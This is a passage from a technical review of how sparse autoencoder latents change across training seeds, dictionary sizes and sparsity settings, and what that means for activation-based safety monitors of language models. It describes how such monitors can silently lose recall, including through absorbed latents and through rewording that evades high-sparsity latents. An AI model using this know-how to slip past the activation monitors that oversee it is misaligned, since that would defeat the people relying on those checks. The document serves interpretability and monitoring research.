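| Medieval swords, (0, 5) | 0, 5 | 4, 3 |

Both runs reconstruct both inputs exactly. Yet run A's first latent has a cosine similarity of at most 0.6 with any latent in run B, so it counts as lost. Run A's second latent has a match at 0.8, but the match is misleading because it scores bomb-making above swords, while run A's latent scores swords higher.

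To test whether this mechanism can make latents unstable, the researchers built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 true features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other twenty lay in one two-dimensional subspace. Each sample was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly. The other twenty had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, even though the subspaces that the runs learned for them agreed well above chance.

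The learned latents must have bunched together or tilted out of the plane, in ways that varied with the seed, because rotation within the plane alone would not give such a low figure. If each run spread its twenty latents evenly around the plane, they would be 18 degrees apart, and each would be within 9 degrees of a latent in any other run. The cut-off of 0.7 allows about 46 degrees.

On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents described another run's unstable latents nearly as well as they described the first run's. But this shared subspace is large: by a measure called effective rank, unstable latents use about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable latents. The subspace also covers all unstable latents together, so an operator couldn't use it to detect one particular kind of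 danger. The researchers add that their evidence doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises in this way.

### Concepts on curved surfaces

Some concepts may have no single direction for an SAE to find. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, colour and the day of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for these concepts lie along curves or curved surfaces, such as a loop for the days of the week.

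An SAE can divide such a loop among its latents in many ways, with each latent responding to one part. For example, one run might place three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees around a circle, while another places them at 60, 180 and 300. Either set can reconstruct any point on the circle using at most two active latents. But the closest latents in the two runs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match by the usual cut-off.

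Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and found that they divide concepts up like this. On a curve representing years, some latents responded to a particular final digit and others carried information about the decade. The SAEs also needed far more latents per concept than the concept had dimensions. Bhalla's team argues that we should expect such geometry to produce unstable dictionaries, since different runs may divide a concept in different but equally valid ways. A property like threat severity may well vary continuously too, in which case a single latent would cover only part of its range.

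### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from six statistics of a single dictionary. For each latent, they measured how often it fires, how strongly it fires, the length of its encoder vector, its encoder bias, how much worse reconstruction gets without it, and how crowded its neighbourhood is. Crowding is the average cosine similarity between the latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

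On Pythia-70M, a logistic regression using all six predictors distinguished stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.869. Crowding alone reached 0.816, and firing frequency alone reached 0.610. Removing firing frequency from the six made no difference. The task was easier than the one an operator would face, because Lim and colleagues excluded latents that reappeared in only one of the two other runs.

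The same classifier did almost as well on Pythia-160M as one trained on that model's own latents, with an AUROC of 0.846 compared with 0.852. On GPT-2 it reached 0.772 when the researchers rescaled the statistics to that model, but only 0.414 without rescaling, which is worse than guessing. It also transferred poorly from an early stage of training to a late one (0.697).

Latents in crowded neighbourhoods were more stable than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction but could find different directions in a crowded region. Crowded regions may represent important concepts to which every run devotes many latents. Alternatively, crowded latents may pass the cut-off for a match only because another latent is always close by. The activations are evidence against this second explanation, because matched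 latents fire together, especially in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, where the median correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth.

Lim's team also takes this as evidence against the idea that shared subspaces explain stability. But Gerasimov's mechanism is meant to explain the latents that fail to match, which the correlations don't cover.

### Latents for dangerous behaviour

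No published study seems to have measured how often safety-labelled latents reappear across seeds, though researchers have checked other named latents. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) tested ten latents for spatial relations in PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model, by retraining the SAEs with a new seed and data order. The ten latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between the two runs, versus 0.93 for the whole dictionary. However, over 99.5% of latents kept their position number, which would not happen with independent random starts, so the two runs evidently began from the same dictionary.

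*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of latents for types of reasoning step matched across five seeds. That dictionary had 15 latents, far fewer than a general-purpose SAE. The closest safety-related result is about refusal, and it varies the data rather than the seed. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026), 671 latents from a fixed dictionary ranked among the 800 most associated with refusal in all three data splits.

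Without a direct test, we have only indirect evidence, and it is mixed. Dangerous requests and deception are rare in ordinary training text, and Song and colleagues' frequency table showed that rare latents match less well across runs. Barez and colleagues likewise say that rare or context-specific features vary most. The dictionaries that developers use for audits can also be very large, and overlap generally falls as dictionary size increases.

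On the other hand, frequency was a weak predictor in Lim's experiments, and latents such as "strategic manipulation" are about meaning rather than spelling. Gerasimov's unstable latents were not especially rare either, firing on an average of 1,800 tokens per million, far more often than a bomb-making latent would. Gerasimov's study therefore provides little evidence about latents that fire a few times per million, whether their descriptions are about spelling or meaning.

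Most latents reappear either in nearly every training run or in almost none, so an operator can find out whether their own monitor's latents are stable with a few extra runs. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.95 has a 90% chance of appearing in both of two new runs, compared with 0.25% for a latent with a probability of 0.05.

The operator should compare activations as well as directions. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents in SAEs with perfect reconstruction can have identical directions and never fire on the same input. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combines the relevant differences in one error measure for image models:

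$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the latents' activations, and $r$ is the ratio of their strengths. Li accepts an error of up to 0.25. With equal strengths and both cosines at 0.9, the error is 0.38, so two latents that look like a close match can still exceed this limit. When Li removed matched latents from image models, the model's output changed similarly for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

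### Watching a group of latents

If runs divide the same subspace differently, a monitor that uses the whole group of latents could outlast one that relies on a single latent. The simplest group score is the length of the activation vector's projection onto the subspace. In the plane above, this length is 5 in both runs, so retraining wouldn't affect it. But it is also 5 for both the bomb-making prompt and the sword question, so it can't separate them. A useful monitor also has to track where in the subspace the projection lies.

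A weighted sum can do that. Let $w$ be a direction that separates harmful from harmless inputs. Its score on the SAE's reconstruction is

$$w \cdot \hat{h} = \sum_j (w \cdot d_j)\, z_j + w \cdot b_{dec}$$

The left side depends only on the reconstruction, so two SAEs that produce the same reconstruction of an input give it the same score, whichever latents they use. With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and no bias, the weights are 0.6 and 0.8 in run A, and 1 and 0 in run B. Both runs score the bomb-making prompt at 5 and the sword question at 4, so a threshold of 4.5 separates the two in either run.

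This monitor amounts to a linear probe on the reconstruction, and the latent contributions that make its score interpretable still change with the seed. Both latents contribute to the bomb-making alarm in run A, but a single latent accounts for all of it in run B.

Several results suggest that detection can still work when individual latents don't reappear. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. But the best single latent, chosen afresh in each SAE, detected labelled concepts about as well as before. This fits Nelson and colleagues' result with labelled classifiers, and suggests that an operator who has labels may do better to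 choose a new latent after retraining than to search for the old one.

A monitor may also need more than one latent to detect dangerous behaviour, for reasons unrelated to seeds. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, different kinds of bad training data activated different sets of latents. Adding the direction of the "toxic persona" latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods. A monitor based on that latent alone could miss a model that had mainly become less truthful.

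It is hard to find the right group without labels. Bhalla and colleagues found that latents covering the same concept need not have similar directions, so grouping them by cosine similarity failed. Grouping latents by whether they fire together or exclude each other worked better and recovered concepts such as temperature and political bias. They still consider these groupings unreliable, because many latents respond to a mixture of concepts. None of these studies moved a group monitor from one seed to another and compared its alarms with those of a single latent.

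Even with the right group of latents, a monitor can only use information that the SAE has kept. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a published linear probe for deception in Qwen3-8B on an SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations. The reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's margin, the score by which it separates the two classes. The other 74% was in the reconstruction error, so a monitor could not recover it from the reconstruction with any combination of latents.

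## What happens to a monitor when the dictionary size or sparsity changes?

An operator who retrains an SAE may also want a larger dictionary, to cover more topics, or a different number of active latents. The overlap between features learned from different seeds falls as dictionaries grow. Changing the size or sparsity creates a further problem by altering which inputs a latent responds to.

### Splitting

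Base64 encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in a small dictionary and three in a larger one: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The dictionaries had 512 and 4,096 latents, according to *Towards Efficient Feature-Splitting*. Attackers sometimes hide harmful requests in base64, so someone could well build a monitor on the small dictionary's latent. Moving that monitor to the closest matching latent in the larger dictionary would make it miss some base64 text.

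Suvorikova and colleagues calculate how splitting a latent affects the similarity between activations. If the new latents all keep the old one's direction and divide its inputs among them, the cosine between the old latent's activations and a new one's is the square root of the new latent's share of the old one's total squared activation. With three equal shares, each new latent has a cosine of only 0.58 with the old one, even though their decoder directions match perfectly.

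Splits like this are fairly easy to find with labelled examples. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for them by training a classifier on the best latent for a property, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, the property has probably split. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, words starting with L had two latents, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase, and a monitor that uses both is unaffected by the split.

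### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues measured how much of a larger dictionary is new and how much repeats a smaller one. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 to 98,304 latents, and compared them using SAE stitching. This method inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checks how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the combined SAE counts it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent.

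Testing every combination would take too long, so latents were sorted by their cosine similarity to their closest match in the smaller dictionary. Those below 0.7 counted as novel. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the smallest SAE, and adding all of them to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of these novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smallest SAE has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

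Reconstruction latents have to replace existing latents. The researchers linked latents from the two SAEs whenever their cosine similarity exceeded the cut-off, then swapped each connected group as a whole. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, so the larger dictionary represented similar information more sparsely. The researchers could move gradually from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping groups.

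*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier work as finding that doubling the dictionary size yields about one-third novel latents. A larger dictionary may therefore contain a latent for a danger that the old one missed, but most of its latents rearrange what the old one already had.

### Why sparsity favours compound latents

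Some of the swapped groups linked one latent in the larger SAE to several in the smaller one, which is the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. An SAE with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine latents can instead give each combination its own latent, so a blue square activates only one.

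The sparsity penalty is lower when an SAE represents a blue square with one compound latent instead of separate latents for blue and square. If blue is (1, 0) and square is (0, 1), a blue square is (1, 1). The separate latents each fire at 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A compound latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the same vector by firing at 1.41. With TopK, using one latent instead of two allows another latent to be active. The loss doesn't reward the SAE for keeping a latent that means "blue", and if compound latents replaced it, a monitor for blue things would need three latents instead of one.

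To check whether real latents are compounds, the researchers trained meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on another SAE's decoder directions. They used the directions of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 latents, about four of which are active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

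Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini could pick the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the directions it decomposes, but these results support the idea that large dictionaries partly recombine the contents of small ones.

Neither larger nor smaller dictionaries are clearly better for detection. When Leask and colleagues used the best single latent from each SAE for eight labelled tasks, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy depended on the task.

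### A general latent with gaps

Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general latent remains and seems intact. Chanin and colleagues studied absorption using spelling, where the correct answer is known for every word. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one latent fires on words that start with S and has an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead.

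The "short" latent had taken over the information about the first letter. The "starts with S" component of its direction was about a fifth as large as the general latent's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off strongly affected the model's ability to spell the word. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before switching it off.

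Suppose the feature "starts with S" is (1, 0) and the feature for the word "short" is (0, 1). The word "short" has both features, so its vector is (1, 1), and one compound latent can represent it more sparsely than two separate ones. For this to work, the general "starts with S" latent has to switch off on "short". Its encoder direction changes from (1, 0) to (1, −1), which still gives other S words a score of 1 but gives "short" a score of 0. Its decoder direction stays at (1, 0), so a comparison of decoder directions would show a perfect match even though the latent no longer fires on "short".

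Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial model with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it learned a general latent with this kind of gap. Absorption requires a hierarchy in which the specific feature always implies the general one. Dangerous requests have this hierarchy, since every request for a nerve agent is also a request for a weapon.

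They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language model SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They consider their measure conservative because it counts a case only if the general latent doesn't fire at all and a single other latent clearly takes its place. But they measured absorption only for first letters, so the rate for dangerous topics could be higher or lower. Bussmann and colleagues found a case that involves meaning. In a dictionary of 300 latents, a latent for female words fired on "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer fired on it.

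### A weapons monitor that loses one weapon

Suppose a monitor reads one latent for weapons requests, and its owner tests it on 1,000 such requests and a large set of harmless prompts. The owner then moves to a larger dictionary, in which a new latent for nerve-agent requests absorbs those cases:

| | Number tested | Flagged, old dictionary | Flagged, new dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 500 | 460 | 460 |
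| Explosives | 300 | 280 | 280 |
| Nerve agents | 200 | 180 | 0 |
| All weapons requests | 1,000 | 920 | 740 |
| Harmless prompts | many | 80 | 80 |

Recall, another name for the true-positive rate, falls from 92% to 74%. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, barely changes, from 92% (920 of 1,000 alarms) to 90% (740 of 820). Someone reviewing the alarms would therefore see nothing wrong, and someone reading the latent's strongest examples would find firearms and explosives and keep the label "weapons requests".

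Similarity measures wouldn't help much either. If the old latent fired equally strongly on all 1,000 flagged prompts, Suvorikova's formula gives a cosine of 0.91 between its activations and the new latent's. Even Li's combined error measure is 0.18, within the limit of 0.25, although the monitor now misses every nerve-agent request.

The owner could restore the lost cases by adding the nerve-agent latent to the rule. But a large dictionary may have many absorbing latents, and each covers only a few cases. In the spelling experiments, absorbing latents were often tied to a single word, so a real monitor could miss individual substances, brand names or slang terms.

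### Dictionaries that are too narrow

A smaller dictionary has less absorption but more hedging, which means that its latents mix correlated features together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens when an SAE has too few latents, and that the reconstruction error causes it rather than the sparsity penalty.

In one of their examples, an SAE has a single latent for two features. The general feature, (1, 0), occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with the specific feature, as (1, 1), in another 10%. Suppose the encoder and decoder use the same direction. If that direction is (1, 0), the SAE reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses the specific feature in the second, for an average squared error of 0.10. If the latent tilts to about (0.96, 0.29), the error rises slightly on the first group but falls much more on the second, and the average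 drops to 0.07. Training therefore pushes the latent toward the tilted direction.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because the tilted latent fires no more often than the correct one. Hedging also occurs without a hierarchy. If two features tend to occur together, a latent for one can pick up some of the other, although a strong enough penalty can prevent this when the correlation is weak. For example, a weapons latent in a narrow dictionary might include some chemistry, which would raise the scores of harmless chemistry questions. If two features tend to exclude each other, a latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other, and the penalty makes no difference.

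The researchers measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continuing training, and checking how far the old latents shifted along the new directions, beyond the shift expected by chance. Hedging was most severe in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It decreased in larger dictionaries, but some remained even at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. An operator therefore can't assume that old latents stay the same when a dictionary grows, even if training continues from the old weights.

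Widening a dictionary makes absorption worse but reduces hedging. Every tested width had at least one of these problems. The largest dictionaries tested for hedging still had some, and earlier work by Chanin and colleagues had found absorption at that same width.

### The wrong number of active latents

Changing the sparsity at a fixed width causes similar trouble. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 are active on average. SAEs that allowed 11 active latents recovered the features exactly. With 18, some latents became mixtures of features, but many remained correct. With only 5, every latent was affected.

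A dictionary that mixes features can have lower reconstruction error than a correct one. At 5 active latents, the mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with all the correct features had 4.88. The correct dictionary has to leave out most of the active features, but a mixed latent can cover parts of several at once. An operator who chose between the two by reconstruction error would reject the correct one.

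Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Small groups of latents detected labelled concepts best when about 200 latents were active per token, more than in many public SAEs, which have fewer than 100. In the spelling experiments, however, single latents did best with 25 to 100 active, depending on the layer. With 750 active, some latents seemed cleaner than with 200 and others more mixed, so the same setting may be too high for some latents and too low for others.

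Raising the number can also make rare latents less reliable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether a latent that fires on a text still fires when someone rewords it. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 at three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, with three seeds for each combination. These are the average chances that a rare latent survived the rewording:

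| $k$ | Survival | Dictionary size | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 3,072 | 57.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 6,144 | 58.9% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 12,288 | 57.0% |

Changing the dictionary size made little difference, but quadrupling $k$, the number of latents kept active per input, lowered stability under rewording by almost 15 percentage points, even though reconstruction improved. When $k$ is high, the latents just above and just below the cut-off have similar scores, so a small change in wording can reverse their order. Rewording removed 94% of the latents nearest the cut-off, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Huang's team counts a latent as rare if it fires on 0.5% to 5% of inputs and excludes anything rarer, so the test would probably not cover a latent for bomb-making.

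Evidence from Google DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma 2 suggests the opposite for both dictionary size and sparsity. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports that average sensitivity to similar texts was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. At a given size, SAEs with more active latents were more sensitive. This may be partly because these SAEs use JumpReLU, which doesn't fix how many latents can be active at once. They are also much larger, and the averages include both common and rare latents.

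Changing the sparsity can change the recall of the same monitor rule, and may make the rule easier for an attacker to evade by rewording a request.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced, are an attempt to keep general latents intact in a large dictionary. They arrange the latents in nested levels, for example the first 128, the first 512, and so on up to 32,768. Each level has to reconstruct the activations by itself, and training minimises the sum of the errors:

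$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|h - \hat{h}_m\|^2$$

Here $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Suppose the "starts with S" latent belongs to the first level and the "short" latent to a later one. The first level has to reconstruct the word "short" without the "short" latent. If the "starts with S" latent switched off on that word, the first level's error would rise, so training keeps it on.

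On Gemma 2 2B, this greatly reduced absorption and improved the detection and removal of labelled concepts, but it made reconstruction slightly worse and modestly increased training time. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises similar results from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, in which Matryoshka SAEs kept their performance or improved as they grew, but adds that they don't fully solve these problems.

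*Feature Hedging* identifies a drawback of Matryoshka SAEs that the benchmark scores don't show. The inner levels are very narrow SAEs, so they hedge more. Absorption subtracts specific features from a general latent's encoder, while hedging adds them, so Chanin and colleagues gave the inner levels less weight in the loss to make the two effects partly cancel. With each level weighted at about 0.75 times the next larger one, SAEs for Gemma 2 2B did better on several tests than either ordinary or standard Matryoshka SAEs, and absorption stayed low. No single weighting balances every feature, though, so some latents will still have gaps and others will mix features.

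### When specific latents merge

Increasing the sparsity penalty can also make specific latents disappear into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, a controlled study from September, call this absorption too, although it is a different failure from the gaps in Chanin's general latents. They calculate when it should happen. Suppose $k$ related features are active at once, and each consists of a shared direction of length 1 plus a part of its own with squared length $\alpha^2$. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, representing all the features separately costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. Representing only the shared direction costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The general latent is therefore cheaper when

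$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three active features and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the switch from specific latents to a general one happens at a penalty of 0.375. With one active feature, the specific latent is always favoured. For a monitor, prompts that mention several weapon types favour a general weapons latent, and prompts about one type favour a specific one.

The formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings, but that test compared the two costs directly without training an SAE. When the researchers trained TopK SAEs, the switch occurred within one step of the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries still had a general latent alongside specific ones.

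The evidence from real SAEs is more tentative. The team grouped related words into families, such as kinds of fruit, and measured whether dictionaries for Pythia-160M represented the family more strongly than its members. The correlation with the theory's prediction should be negative, and on families held back for the final test it was −0.61 at one layer and −0.91 at another. Random groups of words didn't produce the same result. But the measure the team registered in advance failed, with a correlation of +0.41, and they developed the successful one afterwards. They tested it on only one model and one family of SAEs.

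*HiPACE* gives monitor owners a reason to check, after an increase in sparsity, whether a latent for one weapon type has become a latent for weapons in general. If it has, a monitor that uses it would start flagging requests it wasn't designed to catch. The paper doesn't predict which cases a general latent will fail to activate on, so owners can't use it to work out where a weapons monitor will have gaps.

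### What carries over to the new dictionary

A new dictionary leaves the language model's activations unchanged, so a linear probe on those activations works as before. But the owner of an SAE monitor has to find new latents and set a new threshold.

A group of latents is more likely than a single match to cover the old latent's inputs. Leask's connected groups are one way to find candidates, but they rely on decoder directions and could easily miss absorbing latents. The "short" latent, for example, had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S". It would be safer to run both dictionaries on the same labelled requests and look for latents that fire where the new general latent fails to.

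Suvorikova and colleagues offer a more systematic version, which divides each old latent's squared activation among the new latents to minimise the total mismatch. In an idealised model of absorption, the absorbing latent's portion equals the fraction it took over, which would be 18% in the weapons example. This result covers four latents in isolation. In a full dictionary, the same activation can be split among thousands of other latents, so the portions are harder to interpret.

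The rule should raise the alarm if any latent in the group fires strongly enough. Requiring several to fire together makes a monitor more selective but can't recover missed requests. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also proves that, for ReLU SAEs, the inputs that satisfy such a combined condition always form a convex region. A combined rule that covers every weapons request therefore also covers any harmless prompt whose activations lie between those of weapons requests.

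A monitor's owner with enough labelled examples can instead fit a new probe over many latents, which did better than small groups of latents in some of the earlier comparisons. The owner then doesn't need to search for absorbing latents, as long as the examples include the cases those latents absorbed.

Validating a monitor after a dictionary change requires separate test examples for each kind of request it is supposed to catch. Suppose one weapon type accounts for 2% of weapons requests and the new dictionary absorbs it completely, so the monitored feature no longer fires on it. Overall recall falls by at most two percentage points, and a random test set of 50 weapons requests has a 36% chance of containing no example of that type. The owner also has to count the misses for each kind, because the remaining alarms will look as accurate as before.

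## Can dictionaries be trained to be more stable, and at what price?

A monitor would be much easier to move to a new dictionary if most of the old latents reappeared in it. Several research groups have changed SAE training to make this more likely. They mostly report how closely separate runs agree, but a monitor's owner also cares whether the latents correspond to something real in the model and whether they detect the right inputs. A method can improve one of these three properties without improving the others.

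### Agreement is cheap

Developers can easily make two dictionaries agree perfectly. Training an SAE twice with the same seed, data and data order produces the same dictionary, apart from rounding differences. A developer could also use the same 16,384 random directions as the dictionary in every run and train only the encoder. The average similarity between runs would then be 1, even though the directions have nothing to do with the model.

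Suppose every run of the toy SAE uses a fixed dictionary with only chemistry, (1, 0), and weapons, (0, 1). The runs then agree perfectly, but they all lack a direction for bomb-making, which is a real feature. The weapons latent alone scores the question about medieval swords above the bomb-making prompt, but a weighted sum of both latents separates the two, so a detector built on this dictionary can still work.

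The same problem affects Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched latents between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think this success probably depended on the shared seed. Two SAEs of the same shape that share a seed begin with the same directions in the same positions, so any latent that training barely moves will still match at the end, even if the layers represent quite different things. High similarity between two Gemma Scope dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that the layers share features, unless someone repeats the comparison with independent seeds.

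### Penalising large weights

The simplest change adds a penalty on the SAE's own weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, used the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda_s S(z) + \lambda_w\left(\|W_{enc}\|_p^p + \|W_{dec}\|_p^p\right)$$

where $p$ is 1 or 2, and the middle term drops out for TopK. Sparse activations alone leave many equally good solutions, and the extra penalty should favour the simpler ones. If every decoder direction has length 1, the decoder's part of the penalty with $p = 2$ is constant, so only the encoder feels it.

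They trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The penalty raised the share of live latents that matched across seeds from under 2% to about 35% by Paulo and Belrose's strict test. But it also eliminated most of the dictionary. At $k = 40$, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose from fewer than 330 to roughly 600.

Stability was also unusually low to begin with. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, while Lim and colleagues found 64% stable on the same model at $k = 64$. The penalty may help less on an SAE that is already more stable.

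Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size to check. The regularised SAEs often had some of the best trade-offs on standard benchmarks, which include detecting labelled concepts. Adding a latent's direction to the model's activations also changed the output in the expected way more often, in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%. These rates cover only latents with a valid description, and 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the regularised SAE had none.

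Losing latents is a serious drawback for a safety monitor. A rarely active latent's weights are penalized as much as any other's but reduce the average error very little, so latents for rare dangerous topics may well be among the first lost.

### Tying directions to the data

An ordinary SAE can place a decoder direction anywhere, including where the model never produces activations. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict this freedom by building each direction from real activations. They first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and store the cluster centres as the rows of a matrix $C$. With one direction per row, the dictionary is then

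$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad W \ge 0, \quad W\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}, \quad \|\Lambda\|^2 \le \delta$$

Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that sum to 1, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of the cluster centres. For example, equal weights on the centres (3, 4) and (0, 5) give (1.5, 4.5), and no weights can give (1, −1). The correction $\Lambda$ allows small departures from these averages, because the centres don't reach the outermost activations.

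On the image model DINOv2, the average similarity between runs rose from 0.542 for TopK to 0.927, while the share of variance explained fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%. Older factorisation methods were about as stable, at 0.925 and 0.933, but explained only 67% and 55% of the variance.

Some of this agreement may simply come from shared initialization. In the published pseudocode, the cluster centres are fixed and each latent starts at one of them, so runs with the same centres start from the same dictionary even if their encoders have different seeds. The similarity figure also covers only directions, not activations.

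Fel and colleagues also ran two tests that a dictionary can't pass through agreement alone. In the first, they compared dictionaries with the directions that image classifiers use to tell classes apart. For the classifier ConvNeXt, the average best match rose from 0.17 with TopK to 0.56 with about 32,000 latents and a loose limit on $\Lambda$. With 512 latents and the same limit, it was 0.12, which is worse than TopK.

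The second test resembles a single-latent monitor. The researchers made collages of four objects and looked for the latent and threshold that best detected a given object. On DINOv2, accuracy rose from the ordinary SAE's 81% to 94%. Always answering "absent" would score between about 56% and 80%, depending on how many kinds of object the dataset contained, so the ordinary SAE's latents added little. Each dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were kinds of object, which made the task easier.

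Archetypal SAEs have the best evidence of the five methods on all three goals, but all of it comes from image models.

### Putting latents in order

Matryoshka SAEs require a few nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activations on their own. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend this to every latent, so that the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on must each do as well as they can. The idea comes from *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014), which trains a network while randomly cutting off the end of its list of units. If $\Lambda_\ell$ keeps the first $\ell$ latents and sets the rest to zero, the loss is

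$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\|h - W_{dec}\Lambda_\ell z\|^2$$

where $p(\ell)$ is the weight on each cut-off. The most useful features should come first in every run, which would remove the arbitrary order that broke the toy monitor. Wang and colleagues offer a proof that, under the spark condition, the best solution recovers the true features in order of frequency. This can only hold if features are similarly strong. A feature that appears in 5% of inputs at strength 10 reduces the error more than one that appears in 10% at strength 1, so it would come first. For a monitor, any order would do as long as it stayed the same.

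Their synthetic data had 100 true directions in 80 dimensions, some far more common than others. Because the truth is known, the experiment separates agreement from correctness:

| SAE type | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the true directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.538 | 0.502 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.531 | 0.480 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 |

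The ordinary SAEs agreed with each other more than with the truth, which suggests that separate runs shared some errors. The ordered SAEs improved much more in correctness than in agreement, so measuring agreement alone would miss most of the improvement. If two runs each have a similarity of 0.814 to the truth and their errors are independent, they should agree at about $0.814^2 = 0.66$, which is almost exactly what Wang and colleagues measured.

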